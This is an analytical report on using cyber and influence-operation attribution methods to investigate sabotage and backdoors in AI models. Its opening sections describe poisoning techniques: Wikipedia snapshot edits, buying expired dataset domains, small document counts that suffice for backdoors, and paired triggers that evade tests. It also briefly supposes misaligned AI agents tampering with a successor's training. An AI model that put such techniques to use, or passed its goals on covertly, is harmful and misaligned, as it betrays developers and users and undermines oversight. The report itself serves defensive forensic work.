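# Using intelligence attribution methods to investigate suspected sabotage or backdoors in AI models

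## What are sabotage and backdoors in an AI model, and what must an investigation establish?

Sabotage of an AI model means deliberately making it worse at its work. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or context is present. Either can look like an ordinary fault from the outside. For example, a model that writes insecure code may have learned to do so from material that an attacker planted or from carelessly collected data, and its output may be the same in both cases. Investigators of computer intrusions and covert propaganda have long faced similar problems, and they use the term "attribution" for working out who was responsible. Attribution for a model has to begin with how developers build it, because each step gives different people a chance to interfere.

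### How developers build a model, and where things go wrong

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the model's predictions fit its training data.

Developers first collect that data, much of it text and code copied from the web. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls this the stage most open to attack and describes two methods that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich demonstrated in 2023. In the first, an attacker makes a malicious Wikipedia edit just before the periodic snapshot of the site, so that the text survives in the copy after editors have removed it from the live page. By a conservative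 estimate, at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents were open to this. In the second, an attacker buys expired web domains that a dataset's index still lists and puts new content there; about $60 bought control of 0.01% of a dataset. Scraped code can also cause problems without an attacker, because it contains many honest mistakes. Cleaning the data can remove surface irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

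In pre-training, the model learns from the whole collection, and an outsider's influence is imprecise. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending models against tampering, calls it "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether planted text survives the developer's filters. But a small amount may be enough. The report cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. If a filter catches 99.9% of the planted text, the report calculates, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, but those 287 million tokens are still only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set. This is better read as an illustration than an estimate, because the calculation assumes that 250 documents would also suffice for a model of five trillion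 weights, several hundred times larger than any in the experiment. Insiders can also make malicious changes to the training settings, according to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for forensic investigators, though an engineer who chooses bad settings by mistake can do the same damage.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, using smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. Most of this material is private, so an attacker usually needs a position inside the company. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of models that act through software tools, considers three ways around that. The attacker can pose as a data supplier. The developer can start from someone else's model that already has a backdoor. Or a compromised web page can cause the developer's own "teacher" model, which generates training examples,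 to produce poisoned ones. Developers can also cause harm by accident at this stage. Experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that even fairly small amounts of incorrect data can make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of that data.

At release, the developer copies the weights to its servers or publishes them for download, and someone with access could replace them with a poisoned version. Files on public model sites may also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a user opens them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes this danger from bad learned behaviour. A safer file format removes the risk of malicious code but doesn't change what the model has learned. Engineers also compress models and rewrite parts of the surrounding software for release, and Staeves and colleagues note that a rewrite can introduce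 ordinary errors as well as backdoors.

Two components, the system prompt and the serving software, are not part of the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation, and anyone who can edit it can change the model's behaviour immediately. The serving software runs the model, fetches documents for it and passes on its output. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators through the software that supplies their random numbers, which is hard to find by inspecting the weights. An outdated instruction or an unannounced software update can change behaviour just as strangely without anyone intending it.

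### Sabotage, subversion, backdoors and poisoning

Banerjee and Aarne sort deliberate attacks by the attacker's goal. Model sabotage degrades the model, making it less capable or more expensive to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's interests. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to spot because performance tests would show the drop. That seems right for a broad decline, but less obviously so for a narrow one in a subject that nobody tests.

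Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. The simplest is a systematic bias, for instance in favour of one government. It appears whenever the subject comes up, so repeated questioning will find it. A backdoor is harder to catch because it links a harmful behaviour to a trigger, and the model acts normally when the trigger is absent. The trigger may be a phrase, a random string of letters or a recognisable setting, such as signs that a piece of code belongs to a US government agency. A careful attacker can require two triggers at once, choosing a pair that the developer's tests are unlikely to contain. The third form is a secret loyalty, where the model acts in the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. An attacker might install it in the same way as a backdoor, and the main difference is that it needs a more capable model. Banerjee and Aarne thought the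 models they considered were not yet capable enough, but that judgement will soon be out of date.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Hershkovitz distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the weights or the training updates directly. A backdoor is one possible result of data poisoning, which may instead produce only a bias or a general decline in performance. An attacker can also install a backdoor without touching the developer's data, by swapping the weights.

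### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of actor and consider nation-states the most likely. States have the money, the skill and a record of attacking sensitive technology. They are deterred partly by the risk of being identified, which would harm their diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. Insiders may be recruits of a foreign service, ideologues or people with a grievance. Banerjee and Aarne give special attention to executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Misaligned AI agents have goals their developers did not intend, and might tamper with a successor's training to pass those goals on. Terrorist groups are the least skilled and would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data.

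These categories overlap, most obviously when a state recruits an insider. Banerjee and Aarne exclude criminals because, they argue, tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware or theft. Hershkovitz includes criminals, along with commercial competitors, activists, hobbyists and firms that act as proxies for a state. The evidence for this longer list is uneven. For example, Hershkovitz writes that several recent poisoning incidents "have been traced" to proxy firms, but names none of the incidents and cites only surveys, attack research and a law journal article. Still, an investigator should probably start from the longer list, because the attacker in Banerjee and Aarne's own example of a real-world attack fits none of their four categories. They say that text in public code repositories gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 a backdoor, and that this was the work of a lone security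 researcher.

### Cause, intent and identity

An investigation of an anomaly, meaning unexpected and possibly harmful behaviour of unclear origin, can produce three separate findings: the cause of the behaviour, whether anyone intended it, and the identity of the person or organisation responsible.

In an invented example, a software company sells a coding model to several hundred customers. One of them, a payments firm, notices that the model keeps writing database queries that an attacker could hijack, and that it does this far more often in the firm's code than in other customers' code.

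The developer searches its post-training data and finds 300 examples that pair the name of the payments firm's internal software library with unsafe queries. Engineers retrain the model without them and the fault disappears, which shows that the examples caused it. The developer still doesn't know whether someone planted them deliberately, because the firm once published some sloppy code that used the library, and a contractor gathering examples could have included it without meaning harm.

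Investigators then find in the access logs that someone used a stolen password to add the 300 examples at night, and switched off the filter that would have caught them. Nobody does that by mistake, so the investigators can be nearly certain it was intentional. They still don't know who did it, because the password belonged to an engineer who was on leave.

Investigators can also establish these findings in a different order. If a contractor had uploaded the examples under her own name, investigators would know who did it before they knew whether she understood what the files contained. Even a confession may not explain the anomaly. Suppose an angry engineer admits planting the examples, but the retrained model still writes unsafe queries because of an old style guide in the firm's system prompt. Investigators would then know who attempted the attack and that it was deliberate, but the attack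 failed, and the anomaly they set out to explain had an innocent cause.

A developer that only wants to repair its model needs to establish only the cause of the problem, but a prosecutor must also establish intent. Intent is especially hard to establish for AI models. Staeves and colleagues point out that developers still train largely by trying different configurations and keeping the most successful, so a given training choice does not reliably reveal an intention behind it. Investigators can therefore rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by itself. The experiments on incorrect training data support this, since the model's response depends on the data and not on the supplier's motive.

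### How the evidence differs from that of an intrusion

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker often leaves a program behind. Analysts can take it apart instruction by instruction, and the servers it contacts and the habits of its programmer point towards whoever wrote or ran it. The security company Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* says that reverse engineering can yield a total description of what a program does, but that nobody has anything close for a model, even when its weights are public. "Total" is an overstatement, since the makers of malicious software work hard to obscure their code, but programs are still easier to analyze than models.

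A learned behaviour has no single location in the model, because many weights contribute to it and the same weights affect other behaviours. An attacker who poisons the training data writes text, and the developer's own training run turns that text into weights along with everything else. Marks of authorship in the text, such as an account name or a turn of phrase, may remain in the data without carrying over into the weights. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system", whereas security tools could flag a change to a program's code. Cruder interference, such as setting weights to zero, does leave signs in the weights. File checks don't solve the problem, because a matching hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) shows only that the model in use is the one the developer approved, which may itself be poisoned. *Agents of Chaos*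 (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes the general point that signatures, hashes and lineage records do not by themselves establish safe behaviour.

Much of the usable evidence is therefore in records about the model rather than in the model itself. Staeves and colleagues judged that existing forensic methods can address where the data came from, when the abnormal behaviour first appeared, and whether someone replaced the model during deployment. Investigators need new techniques to determine how particular data affected the finished model and what its makers intended it to do. Staeves and colleagues advise starting with audits and version histories and examining the model itself only as a last resort. They tested this scheme on one real inquiry, the US investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car, where most of the 30 AI-related items in the public file were company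 policies and similar documents. A sabotage inquiry might have fewer records to work with, because a saboteur with access to the logs has a strong motive to destroy evidence. Staeves and colleagues treated deliberate destruction of evidence as outside their scope.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) observe in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. In the invented case, the payments firm has its prompts and the model's answers, which may soon be lost if nobody logs them. Only the developer has the 300 examples, so the firm depends on the developer's help, which is a problem if the suspects include the developer's staff.

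### Does a method for models already exist?

Intelligence attribution includes weighing sources, testing rival explanations, and naming an actor with a stated level of confidence. No framework published by December 2026 appears to apply this whole practice to AI models, though intelligence agencies may have unpublished ones.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun come closest, setting out how to collect, preserve, analyse and report evidence about an AI incident. Their list of possible causes includes an innocent one, in which the model works as built but still does harm. They also grade confidence as high, medium or low, according to how much of the system the investigator could examine. However, they use "attribution" to mean linking a behaviour to its likely cause. In their worked example, an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the model's provider traces this to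 poisoned training examples. They do not try to identify who planted those examples. They also acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the workflow across a body of real investigations. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) has a narrower scope. It traces a coding model's malicious output back to the training examples responsible, and considers only cases where a backdoor is the cause.

Other researchers use "attribution" for different tasks. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, ask whether a sample of text can identify the model that wrote it. In an earlier contest, the ML Model Attribution Challenge, entrants used a model's output to identify the base model it descended from. Its founder, Chaudhari, likened the task to nuclear forensics, which traces smuggled material to its origin, and conceded that the intent behind a model's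 use was much harder to determine. *AURA* (2025) instead uses AI agents to name the groups behind conventional cyber attacks. Hershkovitz lists model forensics and attribution among the priorities for future research.

Attribution is well established for intrusions. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security company organises what it knows about an attack, scores the strength of each piece of evidence and tests its conclusion against alternative explanations. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* examines backdoored models that anyone can download and classifies the techniques with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue gives investigators a shared vocabulary for how an attack works, but a match does not identify the attacker, because several unrelated attackers can use the same technique.

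## How do cyber investigators link an intrusion to an actor?

Analysts who investigate intrusions usually need several steps to get from a piece of malicious code to a name. They group incidents that seem related, learn how the people behind them work, and name someone only if the evidence is strong enough, which it often isn't.

### Three levels of question

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats attribution as a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail to. Its Q Model divides the work into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts use logs and recovered code to establish how the attacker got in. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was, including how much preparation it needed, whether it belonged to a longer campaign and whether an insider probably helped. At the strategic level, senior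 analysts and officials assess who was responsible and why.

Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. A log may show exactly which flaw an attacker exploited, but exploit code rarely reveals a motive, so investigators need evidence from outside the victim's network to answer the higher-level questions. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the "aperture". Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government agencies, contractors and universities that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with forensic data, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The added evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies can rarely draw on so many sources, which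 is why Rid and Buchanan expect states to do better at the hardest cases.

The three levels apply fairly well to an AI model. The tactical question is how the behaviour got into the weights, the operational question is what access and inside knowledge that took, and the strategic question is who wanted it done. In the invented case of the payments firm, investigators answered the tactical question by retraining and part of the operational question from the access logs, but they did not answer the strategic question.

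Sometimes one person's carelessness connects the levels. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed the handle "cpyy" in a set of coordinated breaches and traced it through registration data to a man whose online photo album showed military hats and equipment in his office. The researcher matched the pictures to a building in Shanghai that housed a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they note that staff at the security companies FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas. Someone who poisons training data could make the same mistake by uploading it under a username they use elsewhere.

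### The four corners of an intrusion

The Q Model is a guide to asking questions. To record the answers, many analysts use the scheme in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a US Department of Defense report by Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013). The scheme breaks an intrusion into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability against a victim through some infrastructure. Capabilities are tools and techniques, from guessing passwords by hand to elaborate malware. Infrastructure is whatever carries the attack, such as servers, domain names, email accounts or infected USB sticks.

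Formally, an event is a list of features, each with its own confidence value. The four main features (adversary, tools, infrastructure and victim) form the corners of a diamond with five links between them. No link joins the adversary directly to the victim, so an analyst has to approach the adversary through the tools or the infrastructure. Analysts call this pivoting. For example, malware on a victim's computer may contain a server's address, and the server's records may lead to other victims or to the person who rented it. An extended version of the diagram adds a link between adversary and victim for the adversary's social or political motives.

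The adversary corner is usually empty when an intrusion is discovered. Caltagirone and colleagues consider an empty corner useful because it marks what the analyst still has to find out. They distinguish the operator who carries out an intrusion from the customer who benefits from it. They also distinguish servers that the adversary controls from those of an intermediary, who may not know about the attack. The victim usually sees only the intermediary's machines.

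For the tampered coding model, the capability would be the 300 planted examples and the trigger they taught, the infrastructure would be the stolen account used to add them, and the adversary corner would be blank. The victim corner would list both the developer and the payments firm, because the attacker tampered with the developer's model to harm the firm.

Rid and Buchanan warn that the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may make analysts' judgements look more precise than they are. Their warning seems fair, because Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave "confidence" undefined so that each organisation can interpret it. The model is easier to defend as a tool for noticing gaps in knowledge than as a method of calculation.

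### From a cluster to a named actor

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a framework in 2025 that incorporates the Diamond Model. The framework sets out when analysts may say that incidents are related, when they may attribute them to one actor, and when they may give that actor a name.

Analysts begin with an activity cluster, which normally requires at least two related events and a written explanation of why the connection is more than coincidence. In an example from Unit 42, one financial institution receives a phishing email whose attachment has a particular SHA-256 hash. Another institution then reports an infection by a file with the same hash, and a blog post links that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. Two different files practically never share a SHA-256 hash, so both institutions must have encountered the same file.

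That is enough for a cluster. Unit 42 would label it CL-UNK, followed by a number, while the motive was unknown. Once analysts had evidence of the motive, they would change UNK to CRI for crime, STA for a state or MIX for both. On the diamond, the file fills the capability corner and the two institutions fill the victim corner. The server that sent the email might be a first entry for the infrastructure corner. Nothing yet shows that one group attacked both institutions, because two criminals could have bought the file from the same seller. The blog post is not independent confirmation if the blogger learned the hash from one of the two institutions.

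Two AI developers who found the same poisoned file in their training data could open a cluster in the same way. They would have to interpret the match more carefully, because both could have picked up the same public file through ordinary web scraping, even if nobody had targeted either of them.

Unit 42 promotes a cluster of activity to a temporary threat group only when it is confident that a single actor is responsible. It first observes the activity for at least six months, to avoid grouping unrelated opportunists, and maps it onto the Diamond Model. Its analysts look beyond general techniques to the exact commands an attacker types, the settings of their tools, their habits in registering domains and the structure of their code. They also track how these habits change over time. Gradual change suggests one actor refining a method, but a sudden break may mean that two actors are involved,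 so analysts investigate it before promoting the cluster. Unit 42 may shorten the six months if a major incident produces exceptionally rich data, and it observes for longer if data stays scarce.

To name an actor, Unit 42 requires high confidence, strong evidence from several reliable sources, and multiple tracked items at all four corners of the diamond. It also looks for sustained activity over several campaigns, which makes a false flag less likely. A review board drawn from several research teams checks each decision to name a group. Naming a group means giving it one of the company's own labels, such as Stately Taurus, and its members may remain unknown.

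In AI sabotage cases, a temporary group would be a set of tampering incidents, in different models and over several months, that shared the same uncommon habits. A named group would need evidence at every corner, including evidence about the saboteurs from a source other than the tampered models. The waiting period is the hardest part to apply to AI models, because someone who poisons a training run may need to act only once, while an intruder who wants to keep stealing data has to keep coming back.

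### Grading the evidence

Unit 42 grades each piece of evidence on the Admiralty System, which scores the source and the information separately.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: fully reliable | 1: independent sources confirm it |
| B: reliable most of the time | 2: likely to be true |
| C: moderately reliable | 3: may be true |
| D: often unreliable | 4: doubtful |
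| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: not known | 6: impossible to judge |

F and 6 mean that analysts lack the information to judge reliability or credibility, not that either is low. Routine evidence starts with a default grade. Data from the company's own sensors gets an A for reliability, which analysts lower if an intruder may have interfered with the logging. An IP address gets a 4 for credibility, because one address can host many unrelated services and its user can change quickly. Analysts can give it a better grade if, for example, the address is written into the malware and the malware is actively communicating with it.

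An AI developer's access logs would also be rated A by default, unless a suspect could edit them. An anonymous boast about poisoning a dataset would start at F6, and its credibility rating would improve if the developer found the examples it described.

In a case study, Unit 42 used the grades to assess whether Stately Taurus, a Chinese espionage group, had used Bookworm, spying malware that researchers first saw in 2015. Bookworm's programmer had accidentally left a folder path in the program, and the same path appeared in ToneShell, a tool that researchers had seen only Stately Taurus use. The two programs were built eight weeks apart. Unit 42 graded this evidence A2. It gave an A4 to two IP addresses that had served both programs, and an A5 to a shared loading technique whose code was publicly available. Unit 42 then used a formula to combine the grades into a score of 58.4. Any score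 above 32 counts as high confidence.

The conclusion looks sound, mostly because of the folder path, but the arithmetic is harder to trust. A credibility grade of 5 is supposed to mean that information is improbable. Unit 42 marked down the shared loading technique because anyone could have copied it, though nobody doubted that both programs used it. The grade therefore confuses whether an observation is true with whether it points to one actor. The formula is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether it counts connected items twice, such as two addresses that served the same programs. Rid and Buchanan go further and argue that no routine can calculate or quantify attribution, and the analysts they interviewed all distrusted linear checklists. Written grades do at least let a reviewer see which item the conclusion depends on most.

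### Strong and weak overlaps

An overlap is stronger evidence when fewer other people could have left the same trace. Custom tools, odd server configurations and servers that only one group uses are strong evidence, and mistakes can be too. One of Stately Taurus's programs used a web address that imitated Windows Update but misspelled it, and Unit 42 gave that address extra weight when it also appeared in Bookworm attacks. Public tools, well-known exploits and shared hosting are weak evidence because many unrelated people use them.

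Rid and Buchanan give an example of a strong link between Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a later spying program. The two shared important modules, and the code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. But different operators can use the same rare code. FireEye found suppliers, which it called "digital quartermasters", that provide the same software to several affiliated groups.

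An attacker's working hours and language can also be clues to their identity. US prosecutors noted that the hackers they charged in 2014 kept to business hours in Shanghai and cut their servers' contact with infected machines at lunchtime. Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the malware it called Careto. Attackers can fake both kinds of clue, and analysts mainly use them to support a conclusion that already has other evidence behind it.

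With poisoned training data, a strong overlap might be an odd formatting error that a homemade script left in two datasets. If two attacks followed the same published recipe or used files from the same popular download site, that would be very weak evidence that the same actor was behind both.

### How distinctive are attackers' habits?

Security companies often advise analysts to rely on an attacker's habits, because an IP address is much easier to change than a way of working. This advice assumes that habits differ between groups. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) tested that assumption on two public databases in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intrusion techniques and the groups that use them, described 152 groups. Malpedia, a collection focused on malware, listed 800. For each group, the researchers looked for behaviour that the records linked to that group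 alone.

In MITRE's database, 34% of the groups used at least one technique that no other group used, and 73% used software that no other group used. In Malpedia, only 24% had unique software. Saha and colleagues then merged the databases, which gave them 807 groups, and added the software flaws each group had exploited and further techniques extracted from published reports. Even with this added data, 64% of the groups had no distinctive behaviour. The most widely shared program was Mimikatz, which 46 groups used.

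These percentages can mislead because many of the profiles are blank. Only 418 of the 807 groups had any recorded behaviour. Of the 516 groups without a distinctive behaviour, 389 had none recorded at all, and the other 127 had only behaviours shared with other groups. Blank entries also explain most of the drop in the software figure. In Malpedia, only 220 groups were linked to any software, and 192 of those (87%) had at least one program that no other group used. The study is therefore stronger evidence that analysts know little about most groups than that most groups behave alike.

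Gaps in reporting also cause the opposite error, making a common technique look exclusive to one group. MITRE's database linked network denial of service (flooding a target with traffic) to only one group, the Russian hackers known as APT28. Saha and colleagues point out that the technique is fairly common and other groups have probably used it too.

A technique that many groups use can easily look like one group's signature when published reports are incomplete. Suppose ten groups use a technique, and each independently has a 10% chance of having its use recorded in published reports. There is a 65% chance that the technique enters the database at all, and a 39% chance that it is recorded for exactly one group. So when the technique does appear, it will look like one group's signature about 60% of the time. If each group's chance of being recorded were 50%, that figure would fall to about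 1%.

Saha and colleagues looked for single behaviours that identify a group, but acknowledge that a combination of common behaviours might also identify one. Any two groups in MITRE's database shared few techniques, although incomplete records could also explain this. Saha and colleagues also cite interviews with 15 experts on ransomware attribution, who relied on addresses and similar traces more often than on habits, which they considered too generic.

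Records of tampering with AI models are much sparser than either database. An investigator who found an unusual way of hiding a backdoor trigger would have few known cases to compare it with, so almost any method would seem distinctive to one actor.

### A case with the code but no culprit

On 29 March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool present on nearly every Linux system. Freund had noticed that logging into a test machine took about half a second too long, according to *Half a Second*, a self-published history of the affair (Mastronardi, 2026). The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected computer.

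The Intercept (2024) reported that the malicious code came from an account called "Jia Tan", which had contributed to the xz project since at least late 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows how the account gained trust. Jia Tan sent in harmless improvements, and in April 2022 someone called "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that the project was too slow to accept them. The following month the sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, apologised for delays and wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 the account added the backdoor.

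Investigators had the malicious code and a dated public record of the account's work, but they couldn't agree on where its owner lived. On a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2024), one contributor calculated that the account's working day began at 9 a.m. in a time zone that covers mostly Atlantic islands and the eastern edge of South America, and thought the owner was unlikely to be based there. Another replied that changing a computer's time zone is much easier than faking working hours. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reported that the account had submitted the malicious changes well outside its usual hours. It suggested that a second person had used the account, that the owner was in a hurry, or that a team ran it, and the evidence fits all three explanations.

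btw.media draws the line between record and inference carefully. The complaints and their timing are matters of record, while the idea that the complainers were invented personas working with Jia Tan is a well-supported inference. The record doesn't establish the account holder's identity, location, employer or motive. Mastronardi wrote in July 2026 that nobody had ever identified the operator, and perhaps nobody will. An intelligence agency with a wider aperture may know more than it has published.

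For the XZ Utils backdoor, analysts can fill in the capability and victim corners of the diamond, but they have only some accounts and email addresses for infrastructure and a made-up name for the adversary. If the operator created Jia Tan for this one job, analysts have no second operation to compare it with, and Unit 42 depends on such comparisons when it promotes a cluster of activity to a higher level of attribution. Rid and Buchanan wrote that adversaries "reliably make mistakes", but they drew their examples largely from published reports, and companies seldom publish cases in which the attacker made none.

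A stranger could do the same to a public training dataset, contributing good examples for two years before adding bad ones. Investigators would probably have less evidence than they had for XZ Utils, because that project's history tied every change to an account and a date, and text scraped from the web often has neither.

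## How do researchers attribute influence operations?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what an audience thinks or does, often through fake accounts, invented news outlets or forged documents. Investigators rarely have malware to analyse, and most of their evidence is posts and articles that anyone could have written. The faulty outputs of an AI model are ambiguous in the same way.

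### Evidence that innocent people also produce

Forensic evidence can usually settle whether an intrusion took place. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, point out that an influence operation is harder to isolate because it mixes with genuine debate. In 2018, for example, Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to promote a demonstration, but hundreds of real people had already signed up. The adversary hadn't invented the grievance, and nobody could say how much of the protest it had caused.

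*Network analysis and attribution*, Nimmo's handbook chapter for journalists, calls sharing an operation's material "a weak signal" that an account belongs to it. Many ordinary users shared memes from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, because they liked them. Nimmo advises investigators to look for rarer clues, such as mistakes. One article from a suspected Russian intelligence operation misspelled the city of Salisbury as "Solsbury". Searching for the misspelling gave far fewer results than searching for the correct spelling, but a much higher proportion were useful.

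Habits that are ordinary on their own can also help identify an operation when they occur together. An operation known as Secondary Infektion used hundreds of blogging accounts with almost no biographical detail. Each posted one article on the day it was created and never posted again. Plenty of real people abandon a blog after one post, but hundreds of accounts doing so formed a recognisable pattern. The analysis company Graphika and the news agency Reuters spotted this pattern again when anonymous accounts circulated leaked trade documents before the British election of 2019, and Reddit confirmed the match.

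Most anomalies in models are more like the shared memes than the misspelling, since many models that nobody has tampered with also write insecure code or favour one side in a political dispute. In the invented case of the payments firm, investigators would have learned very little from the insecure code alone. The useful clue was that the fault appeared far more often in one customer's code.

### The attribution framework

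Pamment and Smith sort evidence by what it concerns and by who holds it. Technical evidence consists of traces such as IP addresses, behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, and contextual evidence covers the content and its political setting. Each type can come from open sources, a company's proprietary data, or classified intelligence. They also include a legal and ethical assessment, which helps an investigator decide whether to accuse someone publicly but doesn't add to the evidence against them.

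| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Posting, sharing and following | Content, language, politics, who benefits | Libel, research ethics, danger to the researcher |
| Proprietary | A platform's internal data | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus data on earlier takedowns | Commercial and political interests, data protection |
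| Classified | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant | The same, plus intercepts and human sources | The same, plus secret political assessments | Strategy towards the actor, political interests, data protection |

The matrix helps readers see when a confident accusation rests on a single cell, or on evidence its author has never seen. Such accusations are common. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 cited an attribution made by someone else, ten added evidence to one, and four named nobody. The original attribution often came from a social media platform that did not share its technical data. Platforms also gave favoured research teams advance notice of a takedown and pointed them to public examples. A team's report might then look like independent confirmation, even though the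 platform had helped choose the evidence.

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses a smaller version of the matrix. It keeps the three kinds of evidence and the open and proprietary rows, but drops classified sources and the legal and ethical column. Microsoft expected to base most attributions on public data alone, adding data from its own systems only occasionally. Microsoft also warns that asking who benefits can mislead, since several countries may want the same outcome and one country may pose as another.

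The framework's fullest public test is *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a Ukrainian government centre. It calls the method the Information Influence Attribution Framework and adds confidence levels and a scale of state involvement. In one example of behavioural evidence, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. The supposed source was a propagandist's Telegram channel, but the news agency Tass published the story first. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign of central coordination. It's a good clue, though the propagandist could also have spoken to Tass before posting.

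Smith and colleagues conclude that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two categories of evidence, but one indicator in their own main case was not independent. Analysts studying stories about Ukrainian corruption picked out the pro-Kremlin ones partly because they matched Kremlin messages. Smith and colleagues then counted that match as contextual evidence of Russian involvement, although the selection had almost guaranteed it. Better evidence in the same case came from 19 comments, posted by 11 accounts, that followed templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia.

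Someone investigating an AI model could make the same mistake by collecting only anomalies that favour China, for example, and then citing that slant as evidence that China was responsible.

### RT's replacement websites

On 2 March 2022 the European Union suspended access to RT and Sputnik, two Russian state news outlets. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue then looked for websites that might be helping RT and Sputnik evade the ban. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, used four kinds of connection:

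- an official RT social media page had shared the site's address;
- the site used the same name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into IP addresses, as a known RT site;
- the two sites had the same IP address;
- they had the same Google Analytics ID, which tells Google whose account should receive a site's visitor statistics.

Balint and colleagues counted a site as linked only if they could confirm at least two of these. They found 19 alternative RT sites that Europeans could still open, 12 of them created after the ban. On average, 86% of the visitors came from EU countries. They found no such sites for Sputnik.

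Requiring two matches guards against a single coincidence, but some of the four connections are much stronger than others. On 24 March 2022, RT's Spanish account told its followers to try actualidad-rt.com if the usual page didn't work. That is close to an admission and would be convincing without a second match. A shared analytics ID is also strong, although Bellingcat's *The Information Laundromat*, a guide to a tool for comparing websites, warns that a marketing agency might reuse such an ID for several clients. The weakest pair is name servers and IP address, because two strangers who choose the same hosting company may share both, and the two matches would then reflect only one fact. Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, tells analysts to check whether indicators depend on one another in this way before weighing any of them.

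Balint and colleagues were stricter about attributing sites based on content. In a second search, for RT articles about Ukrainian refugees, they found five sites that looked identical to RT but ran on servers they couldn't tie to it, and they declined to attribute these sites to RT. Another 112 sites had copied whole articles, and 32 of these were hosted by the American company GoDaddy. Balint and colleagues did not treat this as evidence of complicity, since GoDaddy has many kinds of customers.

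Researchers later found far more copying but were no better able to explain it. Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, searched for copies of more than 1,500 RT articles and found them on roughly 400 domains. Some of the sites openly credited RT. The researchers could not tell whether a site's owner sympathised with Russia or wanted advertising revenue, or whether RT knew about the copying. Investigators would face a similar difficulty if two AI models had the same strange bias, since one developer may simply have copied material from the other.

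### How much can common features prove?

The second case starts from a single website, fondfbr.ru, which published a false story that Ukrainian authorities had forcibly deported children to Spain. It belongs to the Foundation for Combating Repression, an organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Smith and colleagues looked up the site's technical records and listed what they considered suspicious:

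- The owner had registered the domain through REG.RU, a large Russian company.
- The registration named the owner only as "Private Person", which is unusual for a non-profit organisation.
- The site shared its IP address with about 1,700 others.
- It used free security certificates from Let's Encrypt, which does not check a customer's identity, and renewed them about every 90 days.

Smith and colleagues concede that such features appear in "many benign setups". But they argue that finding them together, especially alongside the known association with Prigozhin, raises confidence that the site is part of a coordinated operation.

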